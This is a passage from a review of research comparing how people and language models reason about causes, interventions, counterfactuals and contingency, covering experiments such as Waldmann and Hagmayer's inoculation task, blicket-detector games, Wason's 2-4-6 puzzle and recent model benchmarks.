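The students treated raising sonin as informative in the chain, where it works through pixin, but much less informative in the common cause structure. They can't have learned this difference from the data, which were identical for both structures and contained no inoculations. Their answers for the chain hardly changed, so they hadn't simply learned to give lower answers to questions about actions.

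The first experiment had the same result with five substances and links that never failed. In one structure, pixin caused both histamine and, through another substance, sonin. All the animals with high histamine also had high sonin. When the doctor raised histamine instead, the students predicted high sonin in 8.5 of 20 animals, close to the correct 10. No group of animals in the data had shown an intermediate rate like this.

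The other two experiments, with 32 students each, tested whether people also use the base rates and causal strengths in the data. The students read that a bacterium gives dogs stomach problems and antibodies, then predicted antibodies in dogs whose stomach problems a vet had caused or cured. On average, they predicted antibodies in 11.2 of 20 dogs when the bacterium was common (16 of 20 dogs) and 7.1 when it was rare (4 of 20). The correct answers were 15 and 5, so the students adjusted in the right direction but by less than half the correct amount. They adjusted to causal strength by a similar proportion, though that result was only marginally significant.

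### How much of the error remains

If an action sets one effect of a common cause, the other effect should be equally likely whether the action makes the first effect present or absent. Subtracting the "absent" answer from the "present" answer therefore gives a measure like MV, which should be zero for actions. The table shows this difference as a proportion of 20 animals, calculated from the averages that Waldmann and Hagmayer report.

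| Experiment | Observed: people | Observed: correct | Set by action: people | Set by action: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, five substances | .72 | 1.00 | .18 | 0 |
| 2, three substances | .58 | .64 | .14 | 0 |
| 3, common bacterium | .81 | .75 | .22 | 0 |
| 3, rare bacterium | .56 | .75 | .12 | 0 |
| 4, strong link to first effect | .33 | .40 | .07 | 0 |
| 4, strong link to second effect | .47 | .55 | .00 | 0 |

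In five of the six rows, the difference for actions is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference for observations. People remove most, but usually not all, of the influence that an action should cut off. The remainder was statistically significant in the third experiment but not in the fourth.

Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some students answered the questions about actions as if they were about observations. If about a quarter did this and the rest answered perfectly, the averages would be close to those found. The spread of the answers gives this some support. In the common-cause version of the second experiment, the standard deviations were 5.9 and 4.9 animals for actions, compared with 4.1 and 1.8 for observations. But answers would also vary more if students were unsure how to answer.

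People made more errors when an action prevented an event than when it produced one. In the first two experiments, the story may have caused this, since some students thought that pushing a normal level down might also push the other substance below normal. That explanation doesn't work for the experiment with dogs, whose stomach problems were either present or cured. When the bacterium was common, curing the problems still lowered the predicted number of dogs with antibodies to 9.0 of 20, when it should have stayed at 15.

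These students also had favourable conditions. They could take notes and look back at the diagram and the 20 cases while they answered.

### Do people undo the causes of a prevented event?

Sloman and Lagnado (2002) tested the same ability with verbal puzzles in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*. They told students that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred, then asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. Someone who cuts the arrow into B should answer yes, because B's absence then gives no reason to doubt A. With this wording, 79% said yes, compared with 36% when the puzzle used "if A then B" in place of "A causes B". The two versions went to 238 students in total, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The difference suggests that people cut arrows only when they read the statements as causal.

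Later puzzles varied whether the question included a reason for the event's absence. The wording "If D did not occur" allows for D being absent because its cause was absent, which "If somebody stepped in to prevent D from occurring" rules out. The percentages below are for the causal versions.

| Puzzle | Said the cause would still occur, absence unexplained | Said the cause would still occur, prevention stated |
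|---|---|---|
| Five abstract events | 74% | 80% |
| Robot activated by either half of a split light beam | 55% | 75% |
| Rocketship in which component A makes B operate | 68% | 89% |

Only the rocketship puzzle, with 78 students, showed a statistically significant difference. The first two puzzles had about 20 students in each group. Students were also told in those puzzles that the initial cause had occurred, so they could answer yes by repeating or extending what they had been told. The rocketship puzzle avoids this because students weren't told whether A was operating. Almost all of them also said that B would stop if A stopped, so they weren't treating the components as unconnected.

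Answering "no" may reflect a reasonable reading of the question when the absence is unexplained, but it is harder to defend after an explicit prevention, when 11% to 25% of students still answered that way. That range is similar to the share of observational influence left in Waldmann and Hagmayer's averages, although the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

Waldmann and Hagmayer describe a later experiment by Sloman and Lagnado that used a causal chain from A to B to C, whose links worked only "most of the time". People knew that A and C had happened, and then imagined that B had not. They were more likely to think A had still happened if somebody had prevented B than if somebody had merely observed that B didn't happen.

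### Learning structure by intervening

In the studies above, people already knew the diagram. Acting can also help people discover it, because changing a cause changes its effects, but changing an effect does not change its causes. In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) gave people data from common-cause, common-effect and chain structures, without clues such as the order of events. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer's summary, people learned something from observation alone and did somewhat better when they could intervene, but still fell far short of ideal.

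*Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) shows where such learning goes wrong. Each of 33 students did one task by observing and another by acting. In one story, a rocket's temperature affects its pressure, which affects whether it launches. The temperature was high in half of the tests, each link worked with probability .80, and nothing else could produce high pressure or a launch. Observers watched 50 tests. Interveners ran 50 and set either the temperature or the pressure in each. Both groups then picked one of five diagrams.

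After observing, students overwhelmingly chose a common-effect diagram, in which temperature and pressure are separate causes of the launch. This diagram doesn't fit the data, because pressure was never high unless temperature was. After acting, students chose the correct chain most often, but their choices as a whole didn't differ reliably from an even split among the five diagrams.

Acting also improved judgments about independence. The students estimated the chance of a launch given high pressure, and again given high pressure and high temperature. In the observed data, both questions were about the same 20 tests, 16 of which ended in a launch, so the two answers should have been identical. Only 8 of the 33 students gave identical answers after observing, compared with 19 after acting.

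But the students seem to have lost track of which events they had caused. Low temperature never led to high pressure, so the correct probability of high pressure given low temperature was zero. When a student set the pressure to high, though, the temperature was still low about half the time. Such a test gives no information about how temperature affects pressure, because the student had determined the pressure. The students' average estimates were well above zero and close to the raw frequencies with these tests included. Lagnado and Sloman point out that the students may have thought they were being asked how often they had seen the combination, in which case their answers were accurate.

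People can also benefit from intervening without understanding that an action makes a variable's usual causes irrelevant. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) again found that people chose the right diagram more often when they could act, and ruled out the explanation that acting had given them better information. Their fourth experiment supported a simpler explanation, that people assume their own action caused whatever changes next. This is a good rule of thumb, but people could follow it without understanding intervention. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students had no such cue, so their predictions are stronger evidence that people do understand it.

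### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual questions often leave open how the imagined change came about. Suppose someone cooked bacon today and the smoke set off a detector. If the detector had stayed silent, would anyone have cooked bacon? A person who imagines silencing the detector directly says yes, because that wouldn't change whether the bacon was cooked, while a person who reasons back to causes considers that the detector might have been silent because nobody cooked.

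*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) found that the order of the questions affects whether people reason back from an imagined event to its causes. People were more likely to do so when the researchers explicitly asked about those causes. When the first question was about the event's effects, most people left the past unchanged.

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues model the judgments of people who do reason back. They give bacon a base rate of .50, each causal link a strength of .67, and the detector a .20 chance of going off for some other reason. If all we know about a day is that the detector was silent, the probability of bacon is .25. People's counterfactual answers tend to be a compromise between such general expectations and what actually happened. With typical settings, the leading model of these judgments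 gives a .39 probability of bacon had the detector been silent. It averages two estimates of hidden conditions (such as a draft that blows the smoke away), one made before the day's events and one made after.

The researchers propose that limited sampling could produce the same compromise. In their "exogenous sampler", a person starts from the hidden conditions that today's events suggest, then changes them step by step, much as in the mutation sampler. In a short run, the conditions stay close to today's, but by the end of a very long run they no longer depend on the starting point. With 12 samples, the answer in the bacon example is .29.

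The models were tested on 47 students, who each made 56 judgments about four hormones in mice. A model that ignored what had actually happened fit worst, so most students were taking the mouse's actual state into account. The exogenous sampler and the leading model fit about equally well, and one or the other was best for about 70% of the students. A version of the mutation sampler that starts from the actual state was best for only 10%. The results are therefore compatible with sampling but don't favour it over averaging. None of the models predicted the full range of answers.

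The questions asked what would be likely if a hormone "had been observed to be absent", so the students also had good reason to draw conclusions about what caused its absence. We can't tell from their answers whether they would have avoided drawing such conclusions if someone had removed the hormone.

### Why calculation problems are a different test

The best-known early test of how language models reason about interventions is CLadder, published by Jin and colleagues in 2023. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. A program generated the questions from causal diagrams and worked out the correct answers by formal rules. Each question includes the probabilities needed to answer it. Guessing would get about 50% right. GPT-4 got about 62%, and about 70% when the prompt led it through the calculation step by step. These scores are out of date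 because the models tested are several generations old.

Even a perfect score on such a test would leave a model's implicit beliefs unclear. If a question gives the numbers for the virus and asks about fever in patients whom a doctor has made to cough, a model that recognizes a textbook problem can delete the arrow from virus to cough, do the calculation and answer .55. The same model might still make the error when a story has no numbers and no hint that the difference between acting and observing matters. For example, after reading that a government forced down a trade deficit, it might raise its estimate of some other effect of low interest rates, as if the smaller deficit were evidence that rates were low.

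Mistakes are ambiguous too, because a model that reasons correctly about interventions can still make arithmetic errors. Waldmann and Hagmayer's task avoids much of this ambiguity. It has correct answers, but the students had to notice for themselves that an inoculated animal differs from one that a doctor has only examined.

### Do predictions about a drug depend on the drug?

A newer paper, *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026), tests language models on real interventions by asking them to predict the results of clinical trials from the trials' registered plans. Most of these trials assigned treatment at random, so the difference between the groups is the result of an intervention. The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered. For each comparison, the models predicted how much the outcome rate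 would differ between the treatment and comparison groups.

Each model made every prediction twice, once with the full plan and once with the treatment's name and description hidden. Koyun defines "interventional skill" as

1 − (average squared error with the treatment shown / average squared error with it hidden)

A score of zero means that knowing the treatment didn't improve the prediction. This matters because a model can predict a trial's result fairly well from the disease, the patients and the way the trial measures recovery.

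| Model | Interventional skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .20 | .08 to .31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .08 | −.01 to .17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .08 | .00 to .15 |
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | −.12 | −.21 to −.05 |

Claude Sonnet 5 clearly used information about the treatment, but most of its accuracy didn't depend on it. Its squared error was 57% lower than that of always predicting the average result when it knew the treatment, and 46% lower when it didn't. Even a perfect predictor would reach an interventional skill of only about .82 on this measure because of random variation in the trials.

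The scores probably understate the models' knowledge of treatments, because the rest of the plan contains clues to the treatment. With the treatment hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 still guessed the drug class correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

Koyun also changed the treatment in the prompts. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed the direction of its prediction in 86% of cases, and the statistical model did so in 7%. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions were worse when the treatment was replaced with an unrelated drug, such as an allergy medicine in a heart trial, than when it was hidden. The swap is a fairly easy test because most comparisons were with a placebo or no treatment, so a model could pass by expecting any drug to beat a placebo. The substitution is better evidence that the predictions depend on the particular drug.

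Some of the results may also have been in the models' training data. Koyun could check this only for Llama, because too few trials finished after the two Claude models' training data ended. On 217 comparisons from trials that finished after Llama's training data ended, Llama's interventional skill was .01, with an interval from −.10 to .12. That interval is too wide to show whether memory explains the earlier score.

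Even a high score wouldn't show that a model separates acting from observing. Published trials report what happens when doctors assign a drug, so a model could repeat those findings without removing any arrows from a causal diagram. A test of the distinction would also need a matching question about patients who happened to be taking the drug. Doctors often give strong drugs to sicker patients, so patients taking the drug may do worse than others even if it works.

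### The comparison with people

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a version of Waldmann and Hagmayer's task about substances in wine casks and concluded that the model failed badly. Their result covers only one question structure and a model that predates modern chatbots.

No study seems to have given people and current language models the same seeing and doing questions. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that any agent, human or artificial, that performs well across a wide enough range of changed circumstances must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly. The proof doesn't establish whether a particular language model performs that well, but the chimpanzee task could help test this. On the common-cause version, a model that treats acting as observing should answer about 16 when the doctor raises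 sonin and 4 when the doctor lowers it. A model that cuts the arrow should answer 10 both times, and one that makes the human error should answer about 9 and 6.

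## What do people and models conclude from data and experiments?

In most of the tasks so far, a story stated the causal links, and people or models only had to apply them. In everyday life, people often have to work out from data whether a link exists. They tend to see causes where the data show none, and to assume that each cause acts alone. Researchers have reported both mistakes in language models too, but the evidence for the first is weak. Newer results have changed the conclusions about the second, for people as well as models.

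### Seeing a cause where there is none

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a medicine helps patients recover, and sorts their records into a two-by-two table:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | a | b |
| Did not take it | c | d |

The contingency, written ΔP, is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

If ΔP is zero, patients recovered equally often with and without the medicine, so the records give no reason to think it works. In an example from *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015), 80 of 100 patients recover after taking a pill, and so do 80 of 100 patients who didn't take it. ΔP is zero, although the 80 recoveries among patients who took the pill look impressive.

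*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) reports that people judge real contingencies fairly well. But when the contingency is zero, meaning the outcome is just as likely without the supposed cause, they usually still rate the cause as effective. Psychologists call this mistake the illusion of causality. It is stronger when the supposed cause or the outcome is common, because the two then occur together more often.

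In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) tested how much of the illusion comes from the rating scale people use. Participants saw 32 events in which a machine's light was on or off and the machine did or didn't give a man an electric shock. A shock was equally likely whether the light was on or off. One group then rated the light's effect from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shocks). The other group's scale also ran down to −100 (definitely prevents shocks).

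| How often the light was on, and how often a shock occurred | People | Average rating, one-sided scale | Average rating, two-sided scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 75% | 119 | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| Both 50% | 239 | 43.0 | 17.0 |

The one-sided scale exaggerates the illusion because nobody can give a negative answer to balance the positive ones, many people avoid the end of a scale, and someone who answers at random will average 50. But the ratings on the two-sided scale were also clearly above zero, and poor memory can't fully explain them. In the second experiment, people who used the two-sided scale estimated almost equal shock rates with and without the light, which implied a ΔP of only .04, yet they rated the light at 17.

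These results don't conflict with the accurate judgments of Rehder and Waldmann's students who saw only data, because the variables in those data were related.

### Three models and 1,000 useless treatments

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a similar task. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, stating who had received a treatment and who had recovered. The treatments included invented medicines, acupuncture and paracetamol. The models had to rate the treatment in each list ten times, scoring its effectiveness from 0 to 100 without giving an explanation.

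| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 75.7 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Ratings of zero | 0% | 4.6% | 20.5% |

The models did not rate invented treatments lower than real ones, so they weren't simply relying on what they knew about real medicines. The published averages for a second run, at temperature 0, match those from the first run to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. A third run at the models' default temperatures gave similar averages.

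The lists seem to have had a contingency of zero, or very close to it. In the one example that Carro and colleagues print, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who didn't take it, so the recovery rate is 50% in both groups and ΔP is zero. The summary table printed with the example describes different data, with a recovery rate of about 80% in both groups, but ΔP is again zero.

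If the program built every list like the example, ΔP was exactly zero whenever the patients could be divided in half. Carro and colleagues don't explain how the program handled odd numbers of patients. A list of 21 patients, for example, could have had recovery rates of 47% and 50%, but a difference that small can't explain the ratings.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the models haven't reliably learned to use contingency, and that the results support the view that language models repeat causal language without understanding it. The experiment is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. It had no human group, and people in Ng and colleagues' study gave average ratings of 43 and 57 on a one-sided scale. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but two of the three models' ratings were below both averages.

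The experiment also included no effective treatments, so its results don't show whether GPT-4o mini can distinguish them from useless ones. A model could rate useless treatments too high, at 40, and still distinguish them from effective ones, which it rates at 90, or it could give every treatment 75 and not distinguish them at all.

The models may also have been reluctant to answer zero, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt described 50 as "quite effective", but a model might have chosen it as a neutral middle value. Claude's median rating was exactly 50, so half or more of its ratings may reflect that choice. The order of the patients may have influenced the ratings too. In the printed example, the first 13 patients all took the medicine and recovered, whereas Ng and colleagues randomized the order of events.

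Zero may be too strict a standard. In a noisy-OR, causal strength can't be negative, so anyone unsure about the strength should have an average estimate above zero. In the printed example, only six patients went without the medicine. A person who initially considers every combination of leak and strength equally likely should estimate the medicine's strength at about .22 after reading that list. The estimate falls as lists get longer. Gemini's average of 33 is therefore not far from a defensible answer, but GPT-4o mini's 76 is hard to justify.

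The same models did better when they wrote headlines instead of giving a number. In an earlier paper, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked them to write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about chance correlations. When asked to act as journalists, GPT-4o mini implied a causal link in 35% of its headlines, Gemini in 29% and Claude in 18%. Previous research had found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

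### How strong do people and models expect causes to be?

The estimate of .22 assumes that the person has no expectations about the medicine. Most people have some, and these expectations, called priors, affect every task in which the story leaves out the probabilities. For instance, someone who expects strong causes and a small leak should explain away more than someone who expects weak causes and a large leak.

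Psychologists can measure priors with a method called iterated learning, which resembles the game of telephone. A person sees some data and estimates the causal strengths. A computer uses those estimates to generate new random data, and the next person estimates the strengths from the new data. After enough rounds, the starting data no longer affect the estimates, which reflect what people expected before seeing any data.

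The method works because the prior is the only distribution that a round leaves unchanged. Suppose that strengths come from the prior and that data come from those strengths. If a person then draws an estimate at random, in proportion to how probable each strength is given the data, the estimates will again follow the prior. A chain that starts from another distribution gradually moves towards the prior. If the person instead always gives a single best guess, the chain may settle on a different distribution.

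*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied the method to GPT-4. Each prompt described 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and 16 that were not, and gave the number in each group that had a gene switched on. GPT-4 then estimated how many of 100 unexposed fragments would have the gene on, which gives the leak. It also estimated how many of 100 fragments with the gene off would have it on if exposed, which gives the protein's causal strength.

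Suppose GPT-4 answers 30 and 70. Under a noisy-OR, the gene then has a .30 probability of being on in an unexposed fragment and a 1 − .70 × .30 = .79 probability in an exposed one. The program might draw 5 of 16 unexposed fragments and 13 of 16 exposed ones with the gene on, and those counts go into the next prompt. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each, and further chains in which the protein could switch the gene off.

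The researchers concluded that GPT-4's priors closely resembled those of people in an earlier experiment by Yeung and Griffiths (2015), but they compared the two by eye because the human results were available only as pictures. They also tested whether the measured prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. When a protein switched a gene on, the predictions correlated with the answers at .86, compared with .85 for a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely. When the protein switched the gene off, the measured prior correlated better (.79 against .72) but had a slightly larger average error. The method therefore captured something about GPT-4's expectations, but added little to what the equal-likelihood prior could predict.

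GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mostly of historical interest. The same method could still show whether a newer model that explains away strongly also gives a low estimate of the leak.

### Does one cause suffice, or does it take two?

Priors also concern how causes combine. Developmental psychologists study this with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The machine can follow the any-one rule, where a single blicket is enough, or the joint rule, where it lights up only when all the blickets are on it.

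Suppose the machine stays off with object D alone and lights up with D and F together. Only F is a blicket under the any-one rule, but both objects are blickets under the joint rule. In studies by Lucas and colleagues (2014) and Gopnik and colleagues (2017), people first saw evidence from other objects that suggested one of the rules, and then judged objects like D and F. When the earlier evidence suggested the joint rule, four-year-olds generally applied it to the new objects, but adults tended to stay with the any-one rule.

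Favouring the any-one rule is reasonable when the evidence is unclear, since a single cause is enough in many everyday situations, but it is a mistake when the evidence supports the joint rule. A model that wrongly assumes the any-one rule will also make errors in explaining away, because it will lower its belief in one cause after finding the other, when it should raise it.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game. A language model could put objects on the machine or take them off, one at a time, for up to 32 steps. It then judged which objects were blickets, with a full record of its tests in view. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. With two possible rules, N objects give 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 32 for four objects and 512 for eight.

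The models generally did worse under the joint rule, and worst with eight objects. A program that always chose the most informative test identified every blicket under both rules in a similar number of steps, so the joint rule isn't harder in itself.

Poor tests were part of the reason. Under the joint rule, all the models answered better when given the program's test results than when given GPT-4o's. But some models also drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Even with the program's results, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to perfect accuracy, and GPT-4o still did worse under the joint rule than under the any-one rule.

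Given the same kind of evidence as in the human studies, most models answered more like adults than like four-year-olds. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models learned to answer this way from text written mostly by adults. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't compare models trained on different text, so they can't confirm it.

They also weakened the preference by having models list possible explanations, discarding duplicates, treating the rest as equally likely, and telling the models to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. Models solved more joint-rule problems this way, presumably because the list kept them from overlooking less obvious explanations.

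### Adults who choose their own tests

Adults in the earlier studies watched a few tests that the experimenter chose. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for the any-one rule survives when adults can experiment. They recruited 306 people for a version with four objects and divided them into three groups of 102. Active participants chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Each observer watched all the tests of one active participant. Each proposer suggested tests but saw the results of an active participant's tests instead. Half of each group had a machine with the joint rule.

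| Joint rule | Active participants | Observers | Proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified exactly the right objects | 69% | 45% | 12% |
| Chose the right rule | 82% | 69% | 57% |

Active participants clearly did better than observers who had seen the same evidence, so choosing the tests must have helped. People who choose their own tests can check the explanation they have in mind, and they know why they ran each test. The proposers' result is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose, but results that didn't match their own tests could also have confused the proposers.

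The row for objects is the better measure. Participants identified the objects before the experimenters told them about the two possible rules. They then chose between the rules, so they could have been right half the time by guessing.

These results weaken the claim that adults have a fixed bias against joint causes. But active participants still did worse under the joint rule, getting both the objects and the rule right in 67% of cases, compared with 94% under the any-one rule. If adults' preference depends on how they get their evidence, a model can match adults in one version of the task but not in another, which complicates the comparison between them.

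Samiei and colleagues gave six models the active version of the task, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows how often adults and models got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Joint rule | Any-one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
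| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Like adults, all six models did better under the any-one rule than under the joint rule. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally remained below the "top" humans on the joint rule, but the researchers chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. In the joint-rule trials it solved, GPT-5 ran 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for the adults who succeeded.

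A model's lead on this task may not carry over to less orderly situations. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the machine's rule partway through the experiment. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when a program guided them through stages of testing and reflection. A second program, which checked for signs that an established rule had stopped working, kept them from committing to the old rule too early.

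### Choosing tests that could prove a guess wrong

Good experiments include tests that could show a favoured explanation to be wrong. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for supporting evidence instead. In Peter Wason's 1960 study, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and tried to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

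Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 found the rule on their first guess and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fit it. For those whose first guess was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to eight language models, and tested three of them both with and without reasoning before each answer. Without special instructions, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly proposed triples that fit their guess. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of the puzzles, and those with higher ratios tended to find it more often.

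The three Qwen3 models solved more puzzles when they reasoned before answering, even though their tests became more confirmatory, so confirmation bias wasn't the only thing that affected their success. The largest model's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

A test that fits the current guess can still be a good choice, because it can prove the guess wrong if the hidden rule is narrower. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" will learn more from 1, 2, 3, which fits the guess, than from 6, 4, 2, which doesn't. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which tests that contradict the guess are more useful.

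They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. Among models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. Among models that didn't, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second.

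The instruction to think in opposites also helped with blickets, raising average success from 52% to 62% among the five models that reasoned first. So models, like people, may run poor tests partly because nothing in the task prompts them to consider alternatives.

### Repairing a system without explaining it

Success at changing a system can also hide a wrong causal belief. A doctor can bring down a fever without knowing whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on both diagnosis and repair, using simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. In each organism, one gene or signal was stuck in an abnormal state. A model could run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene or switching on a signal. It had to name the fault before proposing a repair,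 so it couldn't use the repair's result to improve its diagnosis.

The table shows average scores for 20 organisms, with partial credit.

| | Repair | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 8% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |
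| No repair attempted | 15% | – |

All seven models repaired organisms more often than they correctly diagnosed them, but so did the simple program, which isn't a language model. The gap therefore comes partly from the task, in which several genes may be able to compensate for a fault but only one diagnosis is correct. The study had no human group, so it doesn't show whether biologists would have a smaller gap.

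The models often misdiagnosed the fault even after running experiments that could help identify it. Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and experiment, and found that the available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms they used for this analysis. Running more experiments didn't make a given model more accurate. When other faults also fit the symptoms at first but experiments could rule them out, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

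To find where the models went wrong, the researchers showed them complete records of earlier experiments. When the models were also given two possible faults and the result each would produce in every experiment, they chose the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out those results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. They could find and interpret decisive evidence, but they struggled to work out what each possible fault would produce.

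The models also had trouble recognizing uninformative evidence. When two faults would produce almost the same result, the right answer was that the experiment couldn't distinguish them. The models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose expected result was slightly closer to the observed one.

Diagnostic accuracy was 71% in sessions where a model had tested the faulty gene or signal in both directions, for example by both blocking and boosting a gene, and 4% where it had tested in only one direction. Testing both ways may make the evidence clearer, but a model that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly. Researchers could separate these explanations by requiring models to test every gene they consider in both directions.

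## How should a test of a model's causal beliefs be built?

A good test uses new stories in many wordings, compares the model's numerical answers with its choices, and gives people exactly the same text. Without these precautions, a test can appear to find a human error that the model doesn't make, or miss one that it does.

### Published questions

The best-known questions are the most likely to be in a model's training data. Dettki and colleagues have released Rehder and Waldmann's questions in a form suited to language models, with the students' answers. Later models may have been trained on both, and on papers explaining the errors.

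Kumar and colleagues checked whether their 12 models had memorized the six published diagrams. They told each model only a diagram's source and subject, and asked it to list the variables. If the list was close enough, the model also had to reproduce the arrows. Only 5 of the 72 combinations of model and diagram raised suspicion, all involving the same seven-variable diagram of lung disease. Even then, one of those five models, Phi-4, needed six corrections to a diagram with eight arrows. But a model that can't reproduce a diagram may still recognize it, so passing this check doesn't prove that the material is new to it.

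Another precaution is to use recent material. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda et al., 2025) used causal claims from a dataset published after the training data of most of the nine models it tested ended. This works only until the next generation of models, so a tester should write new stories for each test and keep some of them private. Including a few old questions, each matched with a new version, would show how much familiarity changes the answers.

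### Answers that contradict one another

If a model's probabilities often contradict each other, a Markov violation may be just another contradiction and say little about its causal beliefs.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models for probabilities involving pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero, and so does P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B). When people estimate these probabilities, the first total is close to zero but the second is above zero, and the models' answers followed a similar pattern.

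A pull towards .50 can explain this. Suppose a model moves every probability a fifth of the way towards .50. Correct values of .40, .20 and .60 for the second rule become .42, .26 and .58, so the total is .10 instead of zero. The first rule adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so the pull cancels out. The four models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and the larger ones contradicted themselves less.

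The best newer models give only slightly inconsistent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared two ways of getting the same probability from seven models. In the virus example, a model could give the overall chance of fever directly. It could also give the chance of the virus and the chances of fever with and without it, which together imply an overall chance of .50 × .78 + .50 × .33, or about .55. A direct answer of .65 would be inconsistent with these numbers.

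For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two results differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that remained when Potash reworded the questions. The gaps were close to zero in simple calculations with stated probabilities. For some models, they were largest when the prompt described the evidence in words and the event depended on several linked claims. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers.

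Causal questions allow a similar check. If we don't know whether a feverish patient has the bacterium, the probability that the patient has the virus must lie between the probabilities for feverish patients with and without the bacterium, because it is a weighted average of the two. People probably fail this check too. In Rottman and Hastie's first study, the average answer was lowest when people didn't know whether the other cause was present.

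*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. If a model's answers fail a check against those rules, that is a reason to distrust small differences between the answers, but not to discard them.

### Wording and scale

A test needs more than one wording of a question to distinguish a lasting error from an accident of phrasing. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". With one wording, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted themselves by the same amount on average. Averaging the answers across the three wordings largely removed GLM's contradictions but not Gemini's.

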